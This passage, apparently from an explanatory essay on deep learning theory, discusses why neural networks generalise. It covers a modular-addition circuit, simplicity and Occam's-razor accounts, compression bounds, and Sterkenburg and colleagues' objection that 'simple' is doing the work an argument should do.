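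cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

for a few frequencies k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. For wrong answers, the terms disagree and partly cancel. Nanda and colleagues found each of these steps in the weights and confirmed their role by removing parts of the network.

A memorised table and this procedure both fit the training pairs, so the training examples alone can't explain the change. One plausible cause is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Nanda and colleagues used during training. The procedure handles every pair with the same weights, so it can produce confident answers with smaller weights than a table of separate entries, and the penalty gradually pushes the network towards it.

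Researchers have found similar structure in networks trained on more realistic tasks. For example, Chris Olah and colleagues found that an image classifier detects cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which themselves combine detectors for simpler shapes. The classifier also reuses its simpler detectors for many other objects. This fits the idea of programs made from parts, but these are examples that people managed to decipher, so they may not be typical.

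Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge that its central mechanism is unexplained. Programs are discrete, and changing one instruction can alter everything a program does. Gradient descent changes continuous weights in small steps, using only local slopes. Nobody knows in general why such steps should lead to a compact program.

Gradient descent usually misses the short programs behind parities of many bits, and no efficient method is expected to find those behind pseudorandom functions. An explanation of generalisation based on simplicity therefore has to include an account of which short programs gradient descent can reach. Those for targets whose complex terms build on simpler ones (the "staircase" property) are one candidate, but they are unlikely to cover everything that networks learn.

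### Does calling a function simple explain its accuracy?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that all these accounts use the word "simple" where they need an argument. A theorem in classical theory connects the capacity of a class of functions to the generalisation gap. The newer accounts rely on a property of one fitted function, such as small weights, smoothness or a short program, and call the preference for it Occam's razor. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no comparable theorem shows that a function with such a property will predict well.

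The simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. For example, in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) studied simplified networks that correspond exactly to Boolean formulas of one type, which list combinations of bits joined by "or". Random networks were exponentially more likely to compute functions with short formulas, and short formulas also corresponded to small weights. Weight decay strengthened this bias and improved generalisation.

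The parity of seven bits is complicated in this language because its formula needs 64 combinations of seven bits each, but it takes only six operations in a language that includes exclusive or. So saying that the network prefers simple functions is informative only if one specifies the language. A network that preferred short formulas in the second language would have a different inductive bias.

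The compression bounds seem to contradict the objection, because they apply to an individual classifier. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds depend on the prior P and are tight only if the classifiers that fit the data have short descriptions under P. They see this condition as an assumption about the problem. Lotfi and colleagues, for example, justify it by saying that real data sets contain a great deal of structure.

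This reply is only partly convincing. The bound holds for any source of independent examples and any code fixed in advance. If such a code compresses a fitted classifier to 100 bits, the guarantee of 7.2% follows without also assuming that the target is simple. In that case, the short description is evidence that the classifier will predict well.

But the proof supports the objection in another respect. It works because few classifiers can have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that a bad one among them fits the data by luck. A code that gave short descriptions to a strange collection of classifiers would provide the same guarantee. The guarantee depends on the size of the collection, as in the classical theory, and not on whether its members look simple. The bound also doesn't explain why a classifier with a short description fits real data, or why training finds one.

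Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, address the first of these questions by assumption. They suppose that a short program generates the labels, using a basic language with loops, conditions and arithmetic. They then prove that the ReLU network with the shortest description among those that fit the examples will probably be accurate on new ones. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no value in it exceeds B, the error is at most on the order of

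L³V² ln B / n

For example, suppose a network is trained on n random numbers up to N, each labelled as prime or not, without being told what a prime number is. The error is then at most on the order of (ln N)/n. About one in twenty numbers up to a billion is prime, so always answering "not prime" is wrong about 5% of the time. To do much better, the network needs considerably more than (ln N)² examples, or about 430 if we ignore constants.

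This is the kind of theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues ask for, but it depends on where the data come from. It also concerns the shortest network, which gradient descent may never find. For example, a pseudorandom function has a short program, even counting its key. With enough examples, the shortest network that fits them would therefore predict the function well, but any efficient training method would still fail to learn it.

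Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several justifications for assuming that data have simple patterns. One is that the world is simple, which they find too general to explain much. Another is that people make data sets simple when they choose what to measure and how to classify it. This is plausible for labelled photographs, but less so for text collected from the internet, because people do little to it beyond gathering it.

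The remaining option is to study which preferences suit which kinds of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. In 2025, Damien Teney and colleagues found that the preference of ReLU networks is close to the best possible for classifying images, but not for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. A network that can fit both images and tables can therefore have a preference that suits only the images.
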